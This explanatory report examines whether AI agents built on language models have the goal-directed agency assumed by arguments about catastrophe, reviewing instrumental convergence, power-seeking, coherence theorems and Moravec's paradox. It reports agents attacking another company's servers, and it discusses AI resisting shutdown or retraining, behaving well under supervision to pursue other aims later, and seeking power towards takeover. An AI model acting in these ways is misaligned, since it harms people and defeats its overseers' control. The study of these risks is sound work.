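# Whether AI built on language models lacks the goal-directed agency that alignment arguments assume

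## The claim and the terms it uses

Goal-directed agency is the capacity to choose actions for their expected effect on an outcome and to change them when circumstances change. Animals have this capacity, but researchers disagree about whether AI systems built on language models, such as the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, do. A language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict text and then adjust with further training. The disagreement matters because the best-known arguments that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe involve a machine pursuing goals its makers did not intend. Some neuroscientists and AI researchers think that the ability to pursue goals in a changing world evolved early and is the hard part of intelligence, while language came late and was fairly easy to add. If they are right, AI that starts from language may lack the agency that those arguments assume.

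The idea appears in NeuroAI, a field that uses neuroscience to build AI and AI to understand brains. *NeuroAI and the hidden complexity of agency*, an essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, opens with a mouse that raids a pantry day after day, behaving more autonomously than the most sophisticated robots. Comparing the mouse with a thermostat and a coding agent (an AI program that writes and repairs software) helps to distinguish several meanings of "agency".

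### How developers make a language agent

Language models are first trained to predict text. Developers gather text from across the internet and cut it into tokens, short pieces that each have a number. The network receives a run of tokens and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The training procedure compares this output with the actual next token and adjusts the network's weights (the strengths of the connections between its units) so that it would have given that token a higher probability. In symbols, training lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the whole text, where xₜ is the token at position t. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that this stage uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives.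 Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, since both follow questions on the internet.

Instruction training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on chosen examples, such as requests with good replies, and then usually apply reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when they lead to reward. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), in the original version for language models, people compare pairs of responses, a second network learns to predict which response they will prefer, and the language model learns to score well with that network. Anthropic also trains its model, Claude, with a written account of the character it intends Claude to have. That account, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), reports that training on even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects. It gives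 the example of a model trained always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotions, even when this does the person no good. The model might generalise to a character that puts avoiding blame ahead of the person's needs.

In the next stage, the reward comes from a check, such as whether the final answer was correct or the code passed its tests, instead of from human preferences. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide*, this kind of reinforcement learning is now the dominant way to build reasoning models and agents. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 learned long chains of reasoning from simple rules that rewarded correct answers in the correct format. Agents are trained on tasks that take many steps. *SENTINEL* (2026), a paper on training models to use tools, describes how the model outputs an action, such as a command to run a program, receives the result, acts again, and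 earns reward for the outcome of the task or for steps along the way. A coding agent in training, for example, might be given a faulty program and a set of tests. Imitating recorded examples can only pull the model towards what someone or something else did, but this procedure strengthens whatever sequences of actions ended with the tests passing, even if no human programmer ever worked that way.

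The stages overlap more than this order suggests. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a base model whose first training stage included records of tool use. The developers made some of these by rewriting multi-step texts as sessions with tools, and recycled others from their own reinforcement learning. An earlier version, trained in reasoning but not in tool use, fell well behind a rival base model on most agent benchmarks, even after both had the same introductory agent training. Adding the records closed much of the gap. It also made later reinforcement learning steadier and raised the level of performance it reached. So "text prediction" can now include predicting actions and their results.

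A language agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, memory and a task, so that its outputs become actions. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software around the model, called the "harness", assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of tools, the permissions in force, the current folder and the user's request (for example, to add a diagram to a project's README file). The model outputs either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as running a command that prints the file. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs the command, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model outputs a final message, and control then returns to the user.

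In this design, the agent's memory is mostly the prompt. Each query starts afresh and includes the whole history of the session, which grows with every step. A model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, so when the session passes a threshold, Codex replaces the history with a much shorter substitute. Other designs are more elaborate. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a philosophical paper, uses as its standard example the agents of Smallville, a simulated town by Park and colleagues. These agents choose what to do through a cycle of observing, reflecting and planning, with a language model at the core.

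Whether an AI has agency is therefore a question about the whole system. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, write this system as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H is the harness, E is the environment in which it acts, and U is the user or institution that delegates a task to it. They complain that "more agentic" can refer to a stronger model, a richer harness, a longer-lived task or access to a more consequential environment, and none of these implies the others. For example, a weak model might have the password to a bank account while a strong one can only reply to messages.

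### Four senses of "agency"

*The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) calls for a new definition. In *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), the computer scientist Chai and the philosopher Railton list seven capacities instead of looking for a single definition: representing the environment and oneself, having goals, attaching expected values to possible behaviours, deciding, planning, learning from surprises, and doing all this without outside control. Each comes in degrees, so a system has a profile rather than a single rank. A sponge larva cannot plan, but it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place to settle on a reef. A robot vacuum cleaner learns a map of the room and starts up when dust builds up. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny either of them some claim to agency. A coarser division into four is enough for the dispute about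 catastrophe.

In the weakest sense of agency, an agent is anything that acts. A thermostat that switches on a boiler, a mouse, and a coding agent that edits a file all qualify. A language model that only returns text to a reader barely does. Chai and Railton place motion-sensitive light switches at this level because an outside trigger makes the switches start one of a fixed set of responses.

In this report, "goal-directed agency" means the flexible pursuit of a goal, which requires more than a fixed response. If a window is left open in January, a thermostat will run the boiler all night because it has no other response available. A mouse that finds its usual hole blocked tries another way in. A coding agent whose repair fails the tests can read the error message and attempt a different repair, which looks like the same flexibility. But it is hard to tell from the outside which goal, if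 any, lies behind the behaviour. The agent might be choosing actions that will fix the program, actions that will make the tests pass by any means, or simply the actions that tended to follow such error messages in training. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) applies this point to safety, arguing that success at a task becomes a weak sign of good aims as systems grow more capable, since a system with other aims may find it useful to appear helpful.

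Coherence is the degree to which a system's choices fit one stable set of aims across situations and over time. The thermostat is highly coherent because it has only one target and nothing to trade against it. The mouse has to weigh food against the danger of cats, and if its aims were stable, it would strike much the same balance on any two days when it was equally hungry. A coding agent could pursue goals flexibly within each session but show little coherence across sessions, for example by guarding the user's files in one and deleting them in the next.

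The last term is purposes of one's own, meaning purposes that arise from the system itself rather than from a designer or user. A householder picks the thermostat's temperature and a user picks the coding agent's task, but nobody assigned the mouse its hunger. Shea (2026), in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, uses this criterion to distinguish organisms from AI, and holds that current AI lacks such purposes even when it pursues goals at odds with its users' wishes. He does not think that only living things could ever have them, and already sees "tiny hints" that AI is moving in that direction. The philosopher Tom Cochrane, in Information Age's *Do AI agents have minds?* (2026), grants that AI agents form complex and unexpected sub-goals but compares these to a footballer's aim of getting past a defender, which means nothing outside the game. He thinks living beings generate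 goals because their minds grow out of the work of keeping their bodies alive. Chai and Railton agree that people set most of the goals of today's systems, but add that nothing in the idea of agency requires people to set them.

### The argument in five steps

With those terms fixed, the argument runs as follows.

1. Goal pursuit is old in evolution and language is recent. Worms follow chemical gradients, fruit flies court mates and mice forage, and animals were doing things of this kind for hundreds of millions of years before anyone spoke.
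2. What evolved early is hard to build, and what evolved late is easy. This generalises Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers find checkers easier than the perception and movement of a one-year-old.
3. Language models have the late part without the early one. Developers start from the written record of human thought and hope to reach purposeful action by adding to it.
4. Arguments for catastrophe need the early part. They assume a system that keeps choosing effective means to its ends, and that would therefore seek survival and resources whatever those ends were (the thesis of instrumental convergence).
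5. So those arguments do not apply to such systems.

The "early part" has a rough counterpart in anatomy. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem is chiefly the cortex, which experience can shape for tasks as different as driving a car and producing language. The steering subsystem is centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem, and evolution largely fixed its rules. In the mouse, hunger comes from the steering subsystem, and knowledge of the route to the pantry comes from the learning subsystem. On the five-step view, a language model resembles a brain with a large learning subsystem and a very small steering subsystem.

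Steps 1 and 2 are meant to make step 3 likely, and steps 3 and 4 together imply the conclusion, but only if they use "agency" in the same sense. A coding agent might pursue a user's goal flexibly without having purposes of its own. Whether the conclusion holds for that agent depends on whether a given argument for catastrophe requires an AI to have its own purposes or only to pursue goals flexibly. The conclusion also covers only systems of the kind step 3 describes, and leaves open what happens if developers add what those systems lack.

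The Transmitter's essay on agency, published by April 2025, supports only the first three steps. It calls agency "the ultimate Moravecian challenge" and questions whether developers can get robust goal-directed behaviour by combining modules for perception, planning and action. Yet it also looks to animals for ways to keep AI aligned with human interests, which suggests that misalignment is still a concern. The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* page lists another essay, which urges researchers to learn from the brain before an unaligned agentic system "wreaks havoc". In The Transmitter's *What AI can learn from hunger* (2026), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador describes AI agents that attacked another company's servers after one of them had written that they should do no unauthorised harm. He uses practical definitions, under which a system knows that an action is harmful if it holds that fact internally,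 and cares if the fact changes what it does. He thinks the agents knew but did not care, and he wants AI to have something like the small set of wants that governs an animal.

Others reach step 5, or come close to it. Heylighen (2026), in *Why LLMs are Not Sentient*, argues that present AI does nothing to maintain itself, so no state of the world is good or bad for it, and concludes that the alignment problem is much less severe than many people assume. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that the word "goal" is misleading because it covers both the fixed drives of evolved creatures, including self-preservation, and the narrow targets of digital systems, which have no self to preserve.

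The field is divided among four positions. Heylighen and Boudry, like Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), argue that language models lack the drives of living things, and that most of the danger is therefore absent too. Many in NeuroAI agree that agency is missing but still fear the outcome, either because developers are working hard to add it or because a capable system without stable wants has nothing to keep it following its rules. A third group expects training on long tasks to produce goal pursuit whether or not anyone copies it from animals, which would make step 3 false or soon out of date. A fourth group thinks language agents do pursue goals, but so loosely and inconsistently that the harm they cause would probably resemble an industrial accident more than a deliberate plan.

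## What arguments for catastrophic misalignment assume about goals

The best-known arguments that misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe rest on instrumental convergence, the thesis that the same means, such as survival and resources, are useful for very different final goals. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve something else. The classic versions of the argument, by Omohundro, Bostrom and Carlsmith, assume different kinds of agent.

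### Instrumental convergence in Omohundro and Bostrom

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI of any design would have certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone counteracts them. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, gives the example of a chess robot. The robot cannot play chess when switched off, so by its own standard it should prevent this. It should also acquire more energy and computing power, because they would help it play, and its goal gives it no reason to care whom it hurts in the process.

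Omohundro assumes goal-directed agency from the start. He defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, whether it consists of neural networks or theorem provers. He then argues that self-improvement would make such a system coherent. Because a change to its own software would affect everything it did afterwards, the system would study itself carefully before making one, and state its goals explicitly so that later versions kept to them. It would also remove inconsistencies from its choices. Omohundro expects it to end up with a utility function, which gives every outcome a number according to how desirable it is, and to guard that function against change. The argument about self-improvement is weaker for a system that has no control over how it is modified.

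In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) treats intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and holds that almost any level of it could go with almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis). He then names five things that would help with a wide range of final goals: self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology and more resources. His argument for self-preservation starts from an agent with "some final goal that extends some way into the future". In many situations, such an agent could do more for its goal if it still existed later, so it has a reason to continue existing. This argument assumes that the system has a final goal concerning the future and reasons well enough to see what would serve it.

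Bostrom's argument about resources needs further assumptions. He suggests that even an agent that only wants to make 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources without limit to check again and again that it had made 32. But this holds only if the agent maximises expected utility and the extra checks don't require it to give up anything it values. He also grants that expansion may not be worthwhile for agents that lack easy ways to acquire or use resources, or that have rivals of similar power.

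Bostrom dislikes Omohundro's word "drive". He points out that people have no drive to fill out tax returns, yet people with all sorts of goals do it because it saves them trouble. Heylighen and Boudry think AI is mostly safe because it lacks the drives of living things, but Bostrom already accepts that an AI might place no value on its own survival. He treats survival as a means to an end that could come from evolution, a programmer or a user, so his argument doesn't require AI to have purposes of its own. To answer him, a critic would have to show that AI lacks final goals, or that its goals give it little reason to survive.

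### Carlsmith's planning systems

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out the argument in six premises. He holds that by 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would do so but still look attractive to deploy.
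4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways, collectively causing more than 1 trillion dollars of damage.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith at first put the probability of all six at about 5%, and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022.

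The first premise contains the assumptions about agency. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at tasks that bring significant power, such as hacking, scientific research or military strategy. A system engages in agentic planning if it has objectives, uses a model of the world to work out how to achieve them, and acts on the result. It has strategic awareness if its model represents fairly accurately what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people. The Go program AlphaGo plans, but it has no strategic awareness because it models only the board. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request does not count as a planner unless it chose that text to advance some objective.

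Carlsmith says he does not assume that the system maximises expected utility, or that its objectives are simple, long-term or the same in all circumstances. The system may plan only some of the time, consist of many parts that are not planners themselves, and have no objectives until someone gives it a task. He also doesn't require any particular mechanism inside the system, as long as treating it as a planner predicts its behaviour well. This is close to the behaviourist sense of "wanting", in which a system wants whatever it reliably steers towards.

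His version of instrumental convergence is also conditional. It says that if a system of this kind sometimes plans in pursuit of objectives its designers did not intend, then by default we should expect it to seek power in some circumstances too. He contrasts this with an AI that manages an electricity grid and, during certain storms, supplies town A and neglects town B. The failure could hurt many people, but the AI is not trying to keep control of the grid, so engineers can correct it. The AI would be far more dangerous if it resisted the engineers, or hacked into other computers to calculate how to serve town A better.

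Carlsmith's argument therefore requires much less coherence than Omohundro's. A coding agent that plans only within a session could meet his definition of a planner, although it might not meet his criteria for capability or awareness. He thinks one of the most likely ways his argument could mislead is by relying on unclear concepts of planning and objectives. He also says he would be substantially reassured if planning systems turned out not to be especially useful.

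### The money pump and the coherence theorems

Omohundro's step from goal pursuit to coherence relies on the claim that inconsistent agents lose things they value. The usual illustration is a money pump. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 dollar for each swap to something it prefers. If it starts with A, it will pay to swap A for C, C for B, and B for A, which leaves it with A again and 3 dollars less.

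| Swap | Gives up | Receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | 1 dollar |
| 2 | C | B | 2 dollars |
| 3 | B | A | 3 dollars |

The agent now holds A again but is 3 dollars poorer. The trader can repeat the cycle until the agent runs out of money. Omohundro gives a version without a trader, in which someone prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so wastes time and energy driving in circles.

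Omohundro connects this with the expected utility theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The expected utility of an act *a* is the sum, over all possible outcomes *o*, of p(*o* | *a*) × u(*o*), which is the probability of each outcome multiplied by its utility. The theorem concerns preferences between gambles, and has four conditions:

- **Completeness:** for any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
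- **Transitivity:** if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence:** if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y, when the alternative is Z in both cases.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture is worse.

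Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if some utility function exists for which the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The theorem is not about exploitation and does not imply that any machine will meet the conditions. Omohundro makes the stronger claim that an agent must behave as an expected-utility maximiser or be vulnerable to exploitation. To support this, he would need a separate money-pump argument for each condition, and such arguments depend on assumptions about which trades the agent is offered and how it plans. Bostrom concedes a related point about inconsistent beliefs. A cunning bookmaker could exploit an agent that holds them, but the agent has little to lose by keeping them if it expects to meet no such bookmaker or refuses to bet.

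Completeness is the weakest point. Suppose an agent cannot rank a holiday (A) against a family heirloom (B), and still cannot when 1 dollar is added to either. The agent is not indifferent, because if it were, the extra dollar would decide the matter. It does prefer A to A−, the same holiday for 1 dollar more. A trader might persuade it to swap A for B and then B for A−, leaving it worse off. The agent can prevent this by refusing any option worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up A, it then refuses A−. If its preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades on offer, this rule never forces it to choose something it likes less. The money pump therefore fails even though the agent is not an expected-utility maximiser. Even careful money-pump arguments for the other three conditions assume completeness. The rule does require the agent to remember what it has turned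 down, which could be difficult for a language agent whose harness replaces a long history with a shorter one.

Even a perfectly coherent system might not be goal-directed in any useful sense. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains, crediting the AI researcher Rohin Shah, that any behaviour is consistent with maximising some utility function. For example, suppose a robot twitches at random for an hour, and we assign a utility of 1 to the exact sequence of twitches it made and 0 to every other possible history. The robot then counts as a perfect maximiser, but its behaviour gives us no reason to fear that it would try to seize power.

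*Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* accepts Shah's logic but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* argues that coherence is a relation between what a system does and the preferences inside it. An observer may find preferences that fit the robot's twitches, but the robot itself may have no preference for that sequence. The piece also argues that incoherence has drawbacks, which both give agents an incentive to reform their preferences and influence the processes that create agents.

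This reply works only for agents that already care about outcomes. The person driving between Memphis, New York and Chicago loses nothing if they enjoy the round trip. Training can make an agent care about outcomes, since a coding agent that goes in circles will not earn a reward for passing tests. But then the agent pursues a goal because of its training, and any coherence comes from pressure to pursue that goal efficiently. The theorems do not show that a system without goal-directed agency will acquire it.

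### From useful means to catastrophe

An AI could pursue goals without trying to take over. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. An argument for catastrophe depends on the third claim, which is the strongest. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

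A defender of the argument can reply that the bank is safe only because of those other values, which a misaligned AI might lack. Thorstad answers that language models learn a great deal about morality. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. This is better evidence of what the model knows than of what it would do. Zador's example of the server attack shows that a model can fail to act on what it knows.

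Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses decision theory to examine the claim about pursuit. It imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. A function D assigns a number to every way the world could turn out, with higher numbers for worlds that satisfy the agent more, and the agent picks the act with the highest expected value of D. Gallow calls one of *n* available acts convergent if the agent has a better than 1/*n* chance of choosing it. This is a weak condition, since the agent could still be unlikely to choose a convergent act.

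Gallow finds that the agent is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve its present desires, and acts that give it more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, better cognition, technology or resources. In one of his examples, an agent's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, and stopping to accumulate resources would delay the milk. More generally, if two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour one and infinitely many favour the other. He concludes that instrumental rationality gives at best weak support to Bostrom's claim, in *Superintelligence* (2014), that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of creating superintelligence.

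However, Gallow's random desires are an odd set to study, because a function that assigns arbitrary numbers to whole possible worlds will usually look nothing like a goal such as winning chess games or making a program work. Extra time and computing power often help with goals of that kind. Gallow accepts the randomness for the sake of argument, and thinks it reasonable to suspect that an AI trained for a task would be more likely to want to do that task. His result counts against deriving danger from rationality alone, but we can infer little from it about the goals that developers are likely to produce.

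Researchers also disagree about whether a rational agent would protect its goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a colleague, argues that rationality does not require it to. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it is not failing to take the means to any goal it has. This argument may settle whether the agent is irrational after the change, but it less clearly settles what the agent would do beforehand, when it still has the old goal and its developers propose to retrain it.

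### Turner's theorem on optimal policies and power

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to put instrumental convergence on a mathematical footing. Thorstad describes their model, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward R(*s*) in each state *s*. Later rewards count for less, by a factor γ (between 0 and 1) for every step. A policy is a rule that selects an act in each state, and an optimal policy collects the most discounted reward possible. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as

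Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

where V\* is the value of the optimal policy starting from *s*, and E is the average over the reward functions that the agent might have. Subtracting R(*s*) removes the reward for merely being in the present state, and the fraction keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. So a state has high power if an agent could do well from there under many different rewards.

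For example, suppose an agent can either shut down forever or enter a building with nine rooms, where it can move freely and stay in any room. We shuffle ten different rewards among shutdown and the nine rooms, and assume the agent is so patient that only where it ends up matters. Shutdown gets the highest reward in one tenth of the arrangements. In the other nine tenths, the optimal policy is to avoid shutdown and go to the room with the highest reward.

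Turner and colleagues proved a more general version. Suppose that, once we relabel the states, the futures available from one state include all those available from another. Then the first state has at least as much power as the second under most rearrangements of the rewards. If the agent also cannot reach either set of futures by some other act, moving towards the larger set tends to be optimal. The theorem is therefore about keeping options open. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

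The theorem also doesn't establish what a trained network will do. It describes the policy that would collect the most reward under each reward function. Developers choose particular rewards rather than shuffling them at random, and training then adjusts a network step by step with no guarantee of reaching the best policy. The network may end up with habits that earned reward in training, without representing the reward as a goal or planning to get more of it. Thorstad points out that the model has no account of how an agent learns its values or of the environment that shapes them. He values helping an old lady across the street far above robbing her. Swapping those two values in the model would make him a robber, but that does not show he could easily have become one.

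Thorstad also shows that the result depends heavily on how we divide the world into states. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem favours going there over entering either of the rooms in his example. Either developers could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that all those states are much the same, in which case counting states is a poor way to predict its behaviour.

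It is still reasonable to ask what the optimal policy would be, since training pushes systems towards higher reward and better training might bring them closer to that policy. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar built on Turner's model in a 2023 paper about trained agents. But to apply the original theorem to a language agent, we would need separate evidence that the agent plans and of what it plans for.

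### How much agency an argument needs

Arguments for catastrophe differ from one another more than step 4 of the five-step argument implies. That step says they need the kind of agency that evolved early. We can place these arguments on a scale with four levels.

| Agency required | What the system must do | An argument at this level |
|---|---|---|
| None | Cause harm, for whatever reason | A faulty grid controller cuts off a town, or a person uses AI to build a weapon |
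| Pursuit of one task | Plan for an outcome and work around obstacles until the task ends | An agent takes money or computing power because its task would go better with them |
| Stable aims across tasks | Favour the same outcomes in different tasks and sessions | An AI behaves well under supervision so that it can pursue other aims later |
| A single lasting objective | Judge all its choices by one goal and protect that goal from change | Omohundro's self-improving system guards its utility function |

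The length of the task also matters. Bostrom's reason for self-preservation can apply to an agent with only one task, because the agent cannot finish if someone shuts it down halfway, but the reason disappears once the task is done. An agent with ten minutes of work would also gain little by taking over a second computer, whereas one with a year of work might gain a great deal. To have a reason to acquire resources without limit, an agent needs a goal it can always advance further, or one like the 32 paperclips that it can never be quite sure it has achieved.

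Two premises of Carlsmith's argument require different levels of goal-directedness. His fourth premise, that some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways, requires only that they pursue single tasks. His fifth, that humanity will be permanently disempowered, is harder to support on that basis, because the agents would have to keep their power after their tasks ended. They might do this if they had stable aims across tasks. Otherwise, people would have to keep giving agents new tasks and let them gain so much control that nobody could take it back.

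## The case that goal pursuit is older and harder than language

Every argument above the bottom level of that scale assumes a system that pursues some outcome. Many of the people who doubt that language models do this are roboticists or neuroscientists, and they start from how long evolution took to produce each ability.

### Moravec's paradox and the evolutionary record

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the paradox its usual wording and, in *Mind Children* (1988), offered an explanation. He argued that the sensory and motor parts of the brain hold a billion years of experience of how to survive, while reasoning is "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and works only because that older knowledge supports it. He called abstract thought "a new trick", perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and said it seems difficult only because people have not yet mastered it.

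*Robots That Rove* (Moravec, 1984) described one of Moravec's own robots, the Stanford Cart, which moved a metre at a time, computed for about 15 minutes before each move, and took about five hours to cross a large room. Yet an average computer of the day could add a million large numbers in a second. Moravec thought computers compared so much better with people at arithmetic than at vision because of how brains use their neurons. He estimated that one hundred-millionth of a human brain, rewired as an adding machine, could do a thousand sums a second, so people are slow at arithmetic because their neurons are badly arranged for it. Vision uses a large share of the brain efficiently, and he calculated that computers were about 100,000 times too slow to match it. On this account, perception is hard because it takes a great deal of computation, which gets cheaper over time. Moravec expected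 machines powerful enough for human equivalence in about twenty years.

Later writers gave reasons that would still hold with faster computers. Rodney Brooks, who led the mobile robot group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, concluded from the history of life in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) that language, expert knowledge and reason are fairly simple to add to a creature that already has "the essence of being and reacting". He meant the ability to move around in a changing environment and sense it well enough to survive and reproduce. He judged this ability much harder to achieve because most of evolution's time had gone into it. He also thought that a machine's symbols would be of little use unless its designers built them up from its sensors and movements.

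In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) used this idea to propose the intelligence of a mouse as a sensible first target for AI researchers. He saw no evidence that the human brain uses any basic principle that a mouse's brain lacks, so he thought the gap between a mouse and a person might be much smaller than the gap between the AI of 2019 and a mouse. If so, language and reason might be fairly easy to add once AI matched a mouse.

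| Development | Approximate date | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Simple nerve nets, before brains or eyes | 1 billion years ago | Moravec, in 1984 |
| First vertebrates | 500 to 550 million years ago | Zador; Brooks |
| First mammals | 250 million years ago | Brooks |
| First placental mammals, with the basic layout of the neocortex in place | 100 million years ago | Zador |
| Modern humans | A few hundred thousand years ago | Zador |
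| Abstract thought | Perhaps less than 100,000 years ago | Moravec, in 1988 |
| Writing | Less than 5,000 years ago | Brooks |

None of them dates language separately, though Zador links it to the arrival of modern humans. The date for nerve nets is probably too early, since the oldest undisputed animal fossils are less than 600 million years old. But the argument depends only on the order, which is secure.

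It is much less clear that what took longer to evolve is harder. On Brooks's dates, life began about 3.5 billion years ago, and more than four fifths of the time since then had passed before vertebrates appeared. Life was single-celled for most of that period, so its length is weak evidence of how hard it is to stalk prey. Counting separate origins instead of years also gives a different ranking. Moravec notes that octopuses evolved their intelligence independently of vertebrates, whereas only one living species has full human language. If rarity is a sign of difficulty, language looks harder than goal pursuit.

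Brooks also considered whether evolution sped up because symbols had emerged, in which case AI researchers could skip the early stages and start with symbols. He rejected this because robots that relied on symbols performed worse than robots that tied perception closely to action. But that evidence came from the robots of 1990 and bears only weakly on networks that learn from billions of examples.

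Language models have since undermined one part of the argument. Moravec, Brooks and Zador all expected language and reason to be easy once the older foundation was in place, but developers produced fluent language without first building an artificial mouse. In the interview *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI* (Middlebrooks, 2024), Zador recalls insisting, until the week he tried ChatGPT, that no language model would be any good without grounding, a connection between its words and the physical world. He used to expose models' failures by asking what was wrong with making shoelaces from uncooked spaghetti, but GPT-4 could explain the problem at length. He now thinks language is in some sense a closed system, much as adding whole numbers only gives whole numbers.

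A defender of the older view can reply that language models get their foundation from the people who wrote the text. Moravec criticized a similar shortcut, writing that the founders of AI made a "giant mistake" in expecting to reach full intelligence by "skimming off the conscious surface of human thought" (Hanson and Moravec, 1998). Text mostly records that surface, yet training on it captured much more than he or Zador expected. If a machine can learn the results of human experience from text, it might also learn some habits of goal pursuit, since people write a lot about what they want and how they try to get it.

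### What animals do that is hard to build

Zador's later essay for The Transmitter, published by spring 2025, shifts the emphasis from perception and movement to agency, which he defines as the ability to pursue goals autonomously over extended periods. He suggests that the hardest part may be how "multiple competing objective functions work together" to produce behaviour. An objective function measures how well things are going in some respect, such as food or safety. For a foraging mouse, food matters less after a meal, thirst may then take over, and a dark shape looming overhead overrides both. The mouse has to switch between these priorities day after day, without anyone telling it what to do next.

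Moravec's 1984 essay contains a simple version of the problem. He imagined sending a robot called Uranus to fetch a cup from behind the third door in a corridor. The robot fails to notice one door and heads through the fourth, which leads to a stairwell. A separate program constantly estimates the chance of a drop ahead, and when the estimate is high enough, it overrides the search for the cup and backs the robot away. Moravec thought an observer could fairly say that the robot became so frightened it forgot what it was doing. A programmer can write the rule for switching between two aims, but the task gets much harder with dozens of aims whose importance changes by the hour.

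*Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022) proposed an "embodied Turing test" to measure progress. Its 27 authors included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. An artificial animal, either a robot or a simulation, passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of the living species, whereas a machine passes Alan Turing's original test if a human judge cannot tell its conversation from a person's. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel to jump through trees. Researchers would work up from worms and flies to fish, rodents and primates, and compare each artificial animal with detailed recordings of real ones.

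Flexibility was a large part of what they hoped the test would capture. They pointed out that AI could beat people at the video game Breakout but fail badly if someone changed a few pixels. A self-driving car might treat an empty plastic bag as an obstacle to avoid no matter what, because it did not understand what a bag was. They noted that even worms combine information from different senses and weigh possible rewards against threats.

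The embodied Turing test is a demanding test of skill but only an indirect test of agency. An artificial beaver might pass by reproducing recorded movements, and a system with no body could fail every version yet still choose its actions for their effects. Complex animal behaviour also doesn't always involve working out what to do. Zador's 2019 paper describes related species of deer mice that dig very different burrows. Pups raised by mothers of the other species still grow up to dig like their biological parents. A mouse could therefore dig an elaborate escape tunnel without choosing the design for what it will achieve.

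### How psychologists test for goal-directed action

Brooks made the same distinction between behaviour and purpose in his robots. He and his colleagues built two toy cars, Tom and Jerry, whose whole program fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates. The cars chased moving objects without hitting them because one layer of the program steered towards anything that moved and another braked when something was too close. Brooks stressed that this apparently goal-directed behaviour came from simpler parts that had no goals.

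Psychologists use a test called outcome devaluation to tell whether an animal is pursuing a goal. Suppose a hungry rat has learned to press a lever for food. It may press because it expects the food and wants it, or because earlier rewards have strengthened the habit of pressing. Both explanations predict the same behaviour during training, but they predict different behaviour if the experimenter makes the food unattractive away from the lever and then lets the rat press again without giving it food.

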